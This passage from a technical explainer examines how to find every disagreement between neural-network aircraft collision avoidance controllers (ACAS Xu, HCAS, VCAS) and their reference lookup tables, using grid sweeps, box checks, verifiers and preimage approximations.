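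A counterexample to one of these properties is not always an error. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, which can keep a turn advisory active even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, was an input where the network was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

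With image classifiers, too, a counterexample may not be a real error. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined cases where a slight change to a handwritten digit changed the network's answer. By hand, they judged 79 of 695 counterexamples for one network to be reasonable answers, such as reading an ambiguous 0 as a 6. Developers who have a complete reference table can avoid this doubt by checking whether the network agrees with the table. For any region where the table gives a single advisory, they can use a verifier to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout. Proving full agreement then requires verifying many local properties, one for each region.

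### How far verifiers have advanced

Such a series is practical only if each check is fast, and verifiers are now much faster than Reluplex was. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The ACAS Xu networks, at 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller networks in the competition. The organisers allow 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. These checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

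In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) report running times for their tool, DCut, on these properties. DCut took less than 10 seconds in 90.62% of cases, averaging 0.69 seconds in those, and 146 seconds in the slowest case. It was faster than ReluVal, a tool from 2018, in only 11.58% of cases, but it usually splits the problem into fewer parts. In one case it finished after confirming 17,532 parts, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal.

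Tools of this kind work differently from Reluplex. They calculate bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region. If the bounds rule out a bad output, the region is safe. Otherwise, the tool tests a point in the region. If that point does not break the property, the tool divides the region and repeats the process on each part.

Even fast tools can time out on larger networks. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

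### Agrees, disagrees or undecided

A check on a region can end in three ways. The verdict is *agrees* if the verifier has proved that the network and the table give the same advisory throughout the region. It is *disagrees* if the verifier has found at least one input where they differ, though they may agree on others. Otherwise the region is *undecided*, because time ran out or the calculated bounds were too loose.

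Hjort and Rezine illustrate loose bounds with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, so its output can never exceed 1. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two hidden nodes separately and gives only a range of 0 to 2 for the output. A more careful method that keeps track of x and y lowers the upper limit to 1.5. Neither result proves that the output is at most 1, and no counterexample exists. Repeatedly halving the range of x may never settle the question, because the boundary between the two cases runs diagonally along x = y. DCut cuts along that line and finishes with two parts.

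An undecided region may therefore contain an error or be entirely correct. Suppose a verifier divides the one-dimensional domain at 40 and 45 and proves agreement in the two outer parts. In the middle part, it tries 41 and 44, finds no disagreement and runs out of time, but the controller is wrong from 42.5 to 43. If the developers assumed the middle part was correct, the safety net would be empty and would miss this error. If they flag the whole middle part, they store an interval ten times as wide as the error, but they have proof of agreement for the other 95% of the domain. More computing time could narrow the flagged interval later.

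The competition's scoring reflects the same priority. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided one earns none, and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that guessed would need to be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain points on average.

Developers also have to check what a tool's "agrees" label means. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, can report that a property holds because none of the outputs it sampled came close to violating it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Marzari and colleagues likewise label a region safe if all sampled outputs are safe, and they state the probability that a given share of the region is safe. In a sound identification, a region supported only by such sampling is still undecided.

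Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. Such checks are more important for verifiers like vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which its team built with an AI coding assistant over two months. Because of rounding, an input very close to a switching point can also fall on either side, depending on how the software evaluates the network. The organisers therefore recalculate every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that this cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. Developers building a safety net can avoid this problem by flagging those inputs too.

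### Why a complete list is harder to compute than one answer

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists, if it worked for all networks, would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT is a famously difficult logic problem.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one term true in every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

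y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

y is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A network can calculate this for each of n clauses and add up the results, and the total reaches n only if every clause holds. Deciding whether the output can reach n therefore decides whether the formula can be satisfied. Nobody knows a method that solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

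Listing every violation is at least as hard as proving there are none, because a complete list shows whether any exist. The list also gives the number of violations, or their total volume if the inputs are continuous. Marzari and colleagues note that this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even an estimate within a constant factor of the true value. Some verifiers can still compute the complete set of violations for networks of moderate size.

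These results are about exact lists of errors, in the worst case over all possible networks. A sound identification does not need an exact list, because it can also flag any inputs the search has not settled. When the problem is harder, the search leaves more inputs unsettled, so the flagged set is larger.

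## How can every error on a finite grid of inputs be found?

Developers can find every error on a finite grid by running the network on each grid point and comparing its advisory with the table's. This exhaustive sweep gives the exact disagreement set for the grid, because it leaves no point undecided and lists no correct point as an error. A verifier can't check a region this way because a region contains infinitely many inputs, so it has to analyze the network's internals instead.

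### The sweep step by step

Developers first declare the grid as a set of ranges, each with a step size. In HCAS, the 32 distances run from 0 to 100 ft in steps of 25 ft, from 150 to 200 ft in steps of 50 ft, and so on up to 56,000 ft, where the steps are 8,000 ft. The sweep then goes as follows.

1. Generate every combination of the declared values. For one HCAS network, that means 32 distances × 41 bearings × 41 headings.
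2. Run the network on each combination and take the highest-scoring advisory among those that may follow the previous one.
3. Read the table's advisory for the same combination, with the same exclusions and the same rule for ties.
4. If the two differ, store the combination together with the table's advisory.
5. Check that the sweep visited every declared combination, and that exactly one network is responsible for each.
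6. Run the combined controller, network plus stored answers, over the whole grid and confirm that no disagreements remain.

Step 5 matters because a sweep can skip part of the grid without failing. If one of the 40 HCAS networks is missing from the program's file list, the program checks the other 39, stores their errors and finishes normally, but it visits only 2,097,888 of the 2,151,680 points.

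The 2026 safety nets come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which also publishes rules against such mistakes. Its *SafetyNet Manifest* describes a file that lists the networks, the stored tables and the inputs each one covers. Every permitted input must have at least one network or table responsible for it, and at most one of each. If two networks covered the same input, they could give different advisories, and the sweep might have checked only one of them. The file format can't enforce these rules because that requires comparing several files, so DLR calls for a separate validation program.

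Another rule requires the same number format throughout. Many HCAS angles are multiples of π/20, which a computer can only store approximately, and the 4-byte and 8-byte approximations differ slightly. If the sweep stored an angle in one format and the flight software searched for an exact match in the other, it could miss the entry and use the network's wrong advisory.

The grid can also contain the same situation twice. Bearings of −180° and 180° both mean that the intruder is directly behind. HCAS includes both values for the bearing and for the relative heading, so 2,592 of each network's 53,792 points duplicate others. The sweep still has to check them all, because the network receives different numbers for the same situation and may give different advisories.

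### Which network designs make the fewest errors

Christensen and colleagues used the sweep to compare network designs for the 40 HCAS and 9 VCAS networks. They varied four features:

| Feature | Options | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU | ReLU |
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Nodes per hidden layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50 to 100 |
| Training target | all of the table's scores, or one-hot | one-hot |

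The activation function is the rule each hidden node applies to its weighted sum. For a negative sum, ReLU gives 0, while LeakyReLU multiplies the sum by a small fixed number. GELU follows a smooth curve. A one-hot target marks only the table's best advisory.

These options give 120 combinations, and five runs of each make 600 training runs per network. Each run lasted at most 10,000 passes through the grid and stopped early after 1,000 passes without improvement.

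The median share of errors rose in networks with more than five hidden layers, probably because deeper networks are harder to train. Increasing the number of nodes per layer beyond 50 to 100 barely changed the median, but the results varied much more from run to run. One-hot targets reduced the median share of errors by at least a factor of ten, particularly in smaller networks.

ReLU's lead was unexpected because earlier studies of other tasks had favoured LeakyReLU. Christensen and colleagues attribute it to the table's sharp boundaries between advisories, but they did not test this explanation separately. Their result for one-hot targets conflicts with the earlier safety net study by Damour and colleagues, in which networks trained on scores did better. That study tried one-hot targets on only one design, a wide network meant for learning scores, so neither result can be assumed to hold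 for networks of a different shape.

The final systems use ReLU, one-hot targets and 100 nodes per layer, with three hidden layers for HCAS and five for VCAS. All networks within a system share one design. Christensen and colleagues expect that searching for a separate design for each network would reduce the total size further, especially for VCAS.

### How many errors remained

The final networks' average agreement with the table, 99.65% for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, also holds for each system as a whole, because all networks within a system have the same number of grid points:

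HCAS: 40 × 53,792 × 0.35% ≈ 7,500 errors out of 2.15 million points

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 × 2.23% ≈ 814,000 errors out of 36.5 million points

These counts are consistent with the reported size of the stored tables, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the median share of stored points was one to two orders of magnitude lower for VCAS than for HCAS. In the final systems, the VCAS share is six times higher. Keeping the best of the five runs for each network would explain why HCAS improved on its median, but not why VCAS did worse.

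A few poor networks could account for the difference, because they raise an average without affecting a median. If eight of the nine VCAS networks were perfect, the ninth would need to be wrong at only 20% of its points to produce the reported average. The average is what matters for the safety net, because it determines how many answers the aircraft has to carry.

Christensen and colleagues also suggest why HCAS might be the harder of the two to learn. Angles of 180° and −180° are the same direction, so the network has to learn matching advisories at opposite ends of its input range. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which are the same at 180° and −180°, but leave this to future work.

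### Why the same data can serve for training and checking

Developers normally test a network on examples that they kept out of its training data, because a network can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. Christensen and colleagues instead used the complete grid for both training and checking.

They could do so because their claim covers only the grid points, and the sweep checks every one of them. The 7,500 errors are therefore an exact count rather than an estimate from a sample. If the network has memorised the table, that is what its designers wanted. Choosing the best of five runs does not distort the result either. On a small test set, the best run may have scored well by chance and do worse on other inputs, but a full sweep leaves no grid points unchecked.

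The argument fails if the data cover only part of the domain. A network that finds runways in camera images will receive images that nobody has collected, so its developers need separate test data. The same applies to the collision avoidance networks if they receive inputs between the grid points. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, checking only the 21 stored ranges would have missed the error between 42.5 and 43.

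Sharing the data also hides mistakes in it. Suppose a program swaps "strong left" and "strong right" when it reads the table, and the developers use this program for both training and the sweep. The network learns the swapped advisories, and the sweep counts them as correct. To catch this, the developers need to check their copy of the table against its source without using this program.

### Rounding every input onto the grid

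Developers can also ensure that the network never receives an input between grid points. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding layer in front of the network. If f is the original network and q rounds each input to the nearest grid value, the new controller is

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

The network f can now receive only grid points, so running it on all of them produces every output it can give. In the one-dimensional example, a range of 42.7 rounds to 45, where the network and the table both give "clear". The network still switches at 43, but it never receives a value between 40 and 45, so the error disappears without any change to the network's parameters.

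The method changes only the inputs, not the calculations inside the network. Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that it therefore works for any size or type of network, whereas most verifiers have to model each layer. The method also avoids the rounding errors that can make a verifier's proof unreliable, as long as developers run the sweep on the same implementation that will fly, or on an exact simulation of it.

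Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original ACAS Xu training data for regulatory reasons, so they extended HCAS instead. They allowed four speeds for each aircraft, which increased the number of points 16-fold, from 53,792 to 860,672. They then trained two networks and compared enumeration with the verifier ReluVal on property 9, which requires "strong left" when an intruder is near and the previous advisory was "weak right".

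| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers and nodes | 5 layers of 50 | 7 layers of 100 |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal used several processor cores, while enumeration used one. Jia and Rinard describe their method as tens of thousands of times faster, which is true for the large network when enumeration covers only the 60 points, but for the small network the factor is about 300. A sweep of the whole grid is about 200 times faster than ReluVal for the large network but less than twice as fast for the small one. But a single sweep can check any number of properties and find every disagreement with the table, about 27,000 points for the small network and 12,600 for the large one.

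The two methods also check different controllers. ReluVal checks the original network at every value in the region, while enumeration checks the network with rounded inputs. Enumeration is faster because rounding leaves fewer cases to check.

A partial sweep can easily miss grid points, as the figure of 60 points for property 9 shows. The region for this property contains 5 distances, 2 bearings, 1 heading, 2 speeds for the aircraft itself and 3 for the intruder, and 5 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 60. But the region extends to a bearing of −0.4 radians, which rounds to −0.471, a grid value just outside it. The method's definition requires checking every grid point that an input in the region can round to, which adds a third bearing and raises the total to 90. Sweeping the whole grid avoids this problem.

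The rounding layer adds about 2% to the running time and does not affect accuracy at the grid points. Between grid points, the controller behaves like a table that returns the nearest entry. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because Julian and colleagues had already found nearest-entry lookup effective in simulated encounters. However, rounding gives up the network's smooth output, which Julian and colleagues credit with removing some artefacts of the table's grid and helping the network outperform the table on most of their measures.

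Developers could keep some of that smoothness by rounding inputs to a finer grid than the table's. They could still check properties by enumeration, but the table has no entries at the added points. To look for disagreements there, they would need to compute new entries or choose a rule for filling them in.

### How the sweep grows with the grid

The number of grid points is the product of the number of values for each input:

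N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_d

Doubling the resolution of every input multiplies N by 2ᵈ, which is 8 for an HCAS network (three inputs), 16 for a VCAS network (four), and 32 for an ACAS Xu network (five). Adding an input with 100 values multiplies N by 100.

Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion points for each full-range ACAS Xu network and 130 million for each ACAS Xa network. The ACAS Xa figure is only 32 times the figure for a VCAS network, which already varies all four of its inputs. The ACAS Xu figure is about 22,000 times the figure for an HCAS network, mainly because HCAS fixes both speeds. If the speeds account for nearly all of that increase, the ACAS Xu grid would have roughly 150 values for each speed.

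A usable table may need far fewer points than the estimated 1.2 billion. The early ACAS Xu table had 120 million, or about 2.7 million for each of its 45 networks, after its designers removed points where the scores changed smoothly. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the spacing of the speeds, which the designers can choose.

The next table gives the time for one pass on a single processor core, assuming a million points per second. This is about the rate Jia and Rinard measured for their large network, and it excludes the time to read the reference table. The last two columns show how many errors the sweep would find at the error rates of the final HCAS and VCAS networks.

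| Grid | Points | One pass | Errors at 0.35% | Errors at 2.23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS, all 40 networks | 2.15 million | 2 seconds | 7,500 | 48,000 |
| VCAS, all 9 networks | 36.5 million | 37 seconds | 128,000 | 814,000 |
| Early ACAS Xu table | 120 million | 2 minutes | 420,000 | 2.7 million |
| Full-range ACAS Xa, one network | 130 million | 2 minutes | 460,000 | 2.9 million |
| Full-range ACAS Xu, one network | 1.2 billion | 20 minutes | 4.2 million | 27 million |

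Sweeping the grid for 40 full-range ACAS Xu networks would take about 13 hours. Developers can shorten this by dividing the grid among several processors, because no point depends on another. Larger networks would take longer, but a sweep would still need much less computation than training. Each training pass runs the network on every grid point and also adjusts its parameters, so a sweep needs less computation than a single pass, and training can take up to 10,000 passes. Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

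Building the table also requires a calculation at every grid point, usually repeated many times. Engineers who had enough computing power to build the complete table generally have enough to check the network against every entry.

Enumeration becomes impossible when a network has many inputs. Bak and Tran warn that the number of combinations grows too quickly unless the network has only a few inputs, as controllers often do. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs with two possible values each, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶, too many for any computer to try. The 3-SAT networks in the previous section are hard for the same reason, since every added true-or-false input doubles the number of cases.

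For collision avoidance, storing the errors is a tighter limit than finding them. Developers run the sweep once on the ground for each version of the networks, and the number of errors does not affect how long it takes. But every aircraft has to carry the stored answers, and a finer grid increases their number too. If a network is wrong throughout some region, doubling the resolution of all d inputs puts about 2ᵈ times as many grid points in that region, and each needs its own entry.

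At the HCAS error rate, 40 full-range ACAS Xu networks would make about 168 million errors. For the error entries to fit in the flight management computer's 512 MB, even in a compact format, the networks could be wrong at no more than about 0.05% of grid points, one-seventh of the HCAS rate. They would also have to learn a table with two more inputs than the HCAS table.

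## How can errors between the grid points be found?

If the flight software passes the measured distance, bearing and heading to the network without rounding them, those inputs will nearly always fall between grid points. Developers then have to check infinitely many possible inputs.

In the one-dimensional example, the table gives "turn" at ranges of 20 and 25. Let t run from 0 at range 20 to 1 at range 25, and suppose the network's score for "turn" exceeds its score for "clear" by

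L(t) = 0.3 − t + 2 · max(0, t − 0.5)

This lead is 0.3 at both ends, so a sweep of the grid points finds no error. Halfway between them, the lead is −0.2 and the network wrongly gives "clear". The error covers all ranges between 21.5 and 23.5, and a single ReLU node can cause it.

### How the box check works

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues cut the input space at the table's grid values. Each piece is a box with stored points at its corners. A box has two corners in the one-dimensional example, eight if distance, bearing and heading vary, and 32 if the two speeds vary as well. Damour and colleagues accept a box l if

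decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l)

The set on the left contains every advisory the network gives anywhere in the box. The set on the right contains the lookup table's advisories for the box, taken from its corners. The box from 20 to 25 fails because the network gives both "turn" and "clear" there, while the table has "turn" at both corners. The box then goes into the safety net.

The set on the left is the hard one to compute, because a verifier can rule out an advisory only by showing that at every point in the box some other advisory has a better score. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates outer bounds on a network's outputs. They then ran two slower exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.

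DeepPoly bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Across the box from 20 to 25, max(0, t − 0.5) stays between 0 and 0.5t. Replacing it with the lower line, 0, shows that the lead is at least 0.3 − t, which reaches −0.7 at t = 1. Because this bound falls below zero, DeepPoly can't accept the box.

Suppose a second network has the lead 0.6 − t + 2 · max(0, t − 0.5). Its smallest value is 0.1, so this network correctly gives "turn" throughout the box. DeepPoly's bound is 0.6 − t, which still falls to −0.4, so DeepPoly leaves this box undecided too.

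An exact solver treats the two states of the node separately. When the node is inactive, t is at most 0.5 and the lead is 0.6 − t. When it is active, t is at least 0.5 and the lead is t − 0.4. The lead is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the solver accepts the box. For the first network, the same split produces a counterexample at t = 0.5.

Running DeepPoly first does not cause errors to be missed, because its lines always enclose the real function. Its imprecision only means that the slower tools have more boxes to check.

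### Results for ACAS Xu

Damour and colleagues tested the method on a slice of the ACAS Xu domain, with the aircraft at 438 ft/s, the intruder at 414 ft/s and no time left until loss of vertical separation. They chose these speeds as the worst case in most situations. The slice has 304,000 boxes. For each of three network designs, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly quickly settled boxes where the advisories' scores were far apart. The difficult boxes were those where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

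Damour and colleagues report a 4 kB table extract for each of their two selected designs. At 24 bytes per failed box, that is about 170 failed boxes, or 0.06% of the total. The older networks that Katz and colleagues had checked need 974 kB, or about 40,000 failed boxes (13%). Christensen and colleagues attribute larger table extracts to Damour and colleagues' study, which would put the two selected designs at between 1,600 and 6,800 failed boxes.

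The older networks also do badly at the grid points. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of them with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the table entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it is a turn.

Some of this gap may exist because the tables changed. Boniol and colleagues' tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or 450 million in total, while the early table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million. Even a network that had learned the early table perfectly would disagree with the newer tables wherever the designers had changed an advisory.

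The full problem, which also includes all the other speeds, has about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues print this number as "36,784.10⁶", which an English-speaking reader would take to mean 36.8 billion, but the comma must be a French decimal comma. The tables have 12 values for each speed, and therefore 11 intervals, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 is exactly 36,784,000.

The difference determines whether the full search is practical. At the same average time per box, DeepPoly would need about 30 hours for each design and the exact solvers 240 to 320 days. Developers could divide that work among a hundred processors and finish in a few days. Even 320 days is an underestimate, because five-dimensional boxes are harder to check than three-dimensional ones, and other values of the time until loss of vertical separation need separate checks. With 36.8 billion boxes, the exact solvers would need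 more than 650 years. The full search has not been run, so the published result covers only one pair of speeds and does not apply to an aircraft flying at 430 ft/s.

### Does an accepted box agree with the table?

Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will exactly match the table's. Whether this is true depends on what values the table returns between its stored points.

In about 87% of the boxes, the table has the same advisory at every corner. Whichever corner a point in such a box is closest to, the right advisory is the same, so the network has to give it throughout the box. The other 13% are mixed boxes, whose corners have different advisories. The acceptance rule allows any of these advisories at any point in the box.

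ACAS Xu is stricter than this. According to Boniol and colleagues, it maps each measured state to the nearest stored point and uses that point's advisory, so in the one-dimensional example the reference switches from "turn" to "clear" at 42.5. The box from 40 to 45 has "turn" at one end and "clear" at the other, so the box check accepts a network that switches at 43, even though that network is wrong from 42.5 to 43. The check would also accept a network that gave "clear" from just above 40 to 42.5 and "turn" from there to just below 45, which is wrong almost everywhere in the box.

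Both of these networks also pass a sweep, because they are right at 40 and at 45. Both methods catch a network that switches at 47. It fails the sweep because it gives "turn" at 45, where the table has "clear". It also fails in the box from 45 to 50, because it gives "turn" in part of the box and both corners have "clear".

The box check improves on the sweep in boxes with a single advisory. For example, it found the error between 21.5 and 23.5 that the sweep missed. But the sweep can find errors that the box check misses. Suppose a table has "turn" at 35, "clear" at 40 and "turn" at 45. A network that always gives "turn" passes in both boxes, because each has a "turn" corner, but is wrong at the stored point 40. The same can happen in several dimensions wherever the region for one advisory is only one grid point thick and has the same advisory on both sides. Developers who use the box check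 therefore still need to run the sweep.

The lenient rule is defensible because the designers calculated scores only at the grid points, and those scores are no evidence that switching at 42.5 is safer than switching at 43. A network with a smooth boundary may be closer to the policy that a finer table would contain. But the lenient rule supports only the claim that the network always gives the advisory of some nearby grid point, which is weaker than the claim that it agrees with the table as ACAS Xu uses it.

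Developers who want the stronger claim can put every mixed box into the safety net, regardless of the network's output there. In the slice that Damour and colleagues studied, this would add about 40,000 boxes, or roughly 1 MB. If the full problem had the same share of mixed boxes, 13%, there would be 4.8 million, and their coordinates alone would take about 190 MB. The share would probably be higher, because boxes in the full problem have 32 corners instead of eight and are therefore more likely to include two different advisories.

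Another option is to cut the space halfway between the grid values. Each piece then surrounds one stored point, and the table gives the same advisory throughout the piece. In the example, the piece from 42.5 to 47.5 has the advisory "clear", and a network that switches at 43 fails there. But the table's boundaries then look like staircases, which a network would have to follow exactly, so most pieces along a boundary would probably fail.

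A finer grid doesn't remove the problem either. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) divided the input space of a collision avoidance network into equal boxes and counted the mixed ones, where the network gave different advisories at different corners. With 40 intervals for each of the three inputs, 5.1% of the boxes were mixed. With 200 intervals, the share fell to 1.0%, but there were 125 times as many boxes, so the number of mixed boxes rose from about 3,300 to about 80,000. Refining the grid therefore reduces the volume in doubt but increases the number of boxes a safety net might have to store.

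### Leaving the boundaries out

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues excluded the space around the boundaries. They studied a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, which also uses the nearest stored point. They grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory and covered each group with hypercubes, which are regions with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

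The verifier Marabou then checked whether the network gave the group's advisory throughout a hypercube. If it did not, the program cut the hypercube into four parts and checked each. It repeated this until the parts were about 5% as wide as the full range of each input. The result for each hypercube was the share of its volume where Marabou had proved the network right.

The median share across 45 networks was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%, but one network reached only 67.03%. The median check took 3 seconds.

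This procedure can miss errors. Irfan and colleagues checked only a random sample of about 1% of the hypercubes. Their hypercubes leave out the decision boundaries, where errors are likely, and some areas away from the boundaries, which they left for future work. A smaller gap comes from a difference in coordinates. The table gives the intruder's position as a distance and an angle, but the networks use straight-line coordinates, in which a hypercube has curved edges. Irfan and colleagues replaced these with straight edges that lie inside the curves. Every counterexample they found was therefore real, but they did not check the slivers between the straight and curved edges.

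The hypercubes may also contain less of the space between grid points than their name suggests. The prototype's grid has about 2.4 million points for each network, and the average network has about 76,000 hypercubes, or about 32 points per hypercube. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so any hypercube with fewer points must be flat in at least one direction, and checking it does not test the gaps between grid values in that direction. Since some hypercubes are very large, many of the others must have fewer than 32 points and therefore be flat.

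### Working backwards from an advisory

Developers can calculate where the network gives each advisory instead of choosing regions and testing them. The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. Matoba and Fleuret calculate preimages by working backwards through the network.

1. They start with all outputs in which one advisory, such as "strong left", has the best score. A few linear inequalities describe this set, which makes it a polytope, a region with flat sides.
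2. To go back through a layer of weighted sums, they substitute the formula for those sums into each inequality. The result is a polytope in the layer's inputs.
3. To go back through a layer of ReLUs, they treat each combination of active and inactive nodes as a separate case. Each case gives its own polytope, which may be empty.
4. They repeat this for every layer until they reach the network's inputs.

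The first example network has only one ReLU, so there are two cases. If the node is inactive, "turn" has the better score when 0.3 − t ≥ 0, or t ≤ 0.3. If it is active, "turn" has the better score when t − 0.7 ≥ 0, or t ≥ 0.7. The preimage of "turn" within this box is therefore the ranges from 20 to 21.5 and from 23.5 to 25. The error is the gap between them, from 21.5 to 23.5, but a box check would have flagged everything from 20 to 25.

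Matoba and Fleuret used preimages to work out which states an aircraft can reach during an encounter. The same sets would also give a complete list of disagreements. Let N⁻¹(a) be the region where the network gives advisory a, and T⁻¹(b) the region where the table gives b. Then

D = the union of N⁻¹(a) ∩ T⁻¹(b) over all pairs of different advisories a and b

With the nearest-point rule, T⁻¹(b) consists of one small box around each grid point with advisory b. The software would intersect these boxes with the network's polytopes. If the arithmetic is exact, this method finds every error and flags no correct input, apart from ties on the boundaries.

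As with Reluplex, the difficulty is the number of combinations of active and inactive nodes, although many of them never occur. Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that a preimage takes about as much work as a single exact verification, but they had not proved this. In practice, the method has worked only for small networks. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared four ways of calculating the preimage of one VCAS advisory, averaged over a set of benchmark networks:

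| Method | Regions | Share of the preimage covered | Wrong inputs within the regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Matoba and Fleuret) | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

The exact method took more than an hour and a half, and it could not handle the larger networks in the other tests. The remaining three methods are faster because they approximate the preimage, and they differ in what they can leave out.

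### Approximations that cannot miss an error

PREMAP encloses the network's outputs between linear bounds, much as DeepPoly does. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes how such bounds approximate a preimage, the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy a given condition. Inputs where the lower bound satisfies the condition certainly belong to the preimage and form an under-approximation, while inputs where the upper bound satisfies it may belong and form an over-approximation.

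Developers have to choose the right bound for the purpose. In the example, the lower bound on the lead is 0.3 − t, so the network certainly gives "turn" up to t = 0.3, or range 21.5. If the developers clear only this part, they flag and store the ranges from 21.5 to 25. These include the whole error and some correct inputs, which do no harm.

An under-approximation used to list the errors directly would include only inputs where the network certainly gives "clear", meaning that even the upper bound on the lead is negative. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5t, so the upper bound is 0.3 − t + 2 × 0.5t, which is 0.3 for every t. The list would be empty, even though every calculation was correct and the network is wrong in 40% of the box.

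A search that clears only an under-approximation of the correct region can't miss an error, but it makes the safety net larger. PREMAP left out 9.2% of the preimage in the VCAS test, so developers who used this result would have to store about 9% of the region for that advisory. By comparison, the final VCAS networks of Christensen and colleagues are wrong at only 2.23% of the grid points. Longer runs would leave out less of the preimage, but they are slow for large networks. On a formation-flying task, PREMAP needed 1,002 regions and 656 seconds to cover 78.7% of the preimage, short of the 90% target.

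### Approximations that can miss errors

ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe replace proof with random sampling. ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws 3,500 random inputs from a region. If the network satisfies the property at all of them, the program marks the region as safe. If the network violates it at all of them, the region is unsafe. Otherwise the program halves the region and tries again, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

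On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe regions for Katz and colleagues' property 2 in 27 seconds. These regions covered 97.5% of the property's domain, while a million random inputs gave an estimate of 99.3% for the safe share. On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find a safe share within 1% of the exact one, which an exact method took almost four hours to calculate.

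The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, no more than 0.5% of any region marked safe is unsafe. That may be good enough for comparing two networks, but it is too weak for a safety net. The HCAS networks are wrong at only 0.35% of grid points. If errors were equally common between the points, a program could mark the entire domain safe and still satisfy the guarantee.

A stricter guarantee needs more samples. By Wilks's relation between passed tests and confidence, it takes 1,379 samples to have 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a region is correct. Limiting wrong inputs to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 6.9 million samples per region, and no finite number of samples reduces the limit to zero.

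RF-ProVe (2025) uses fewer regions. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains a set of decision trees, each dividing the input space into boxes. It keeps the boxes whose labelled inputs all have the desired output, tests them with fresh samples and discards any that fail. On the formation-flying task, it covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and 0.3% of the inputs in those boxes did not have the desired output. Without the fresh samples, the error rate was 3.4%, because a box with only a few training points can appear correct by chance.

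The effect of these percentages depends on which regions the developers enumerate. If they enumerate the regions where the network is right, the 0.3% are inputs where it is actually wrong, and the safety net will miss them. If they enumerate the regions where the network is wrong, the 0.3% are harmless extra entries, but the 9.9% of the preimage that RF-ProVe did not cover are missed errors.

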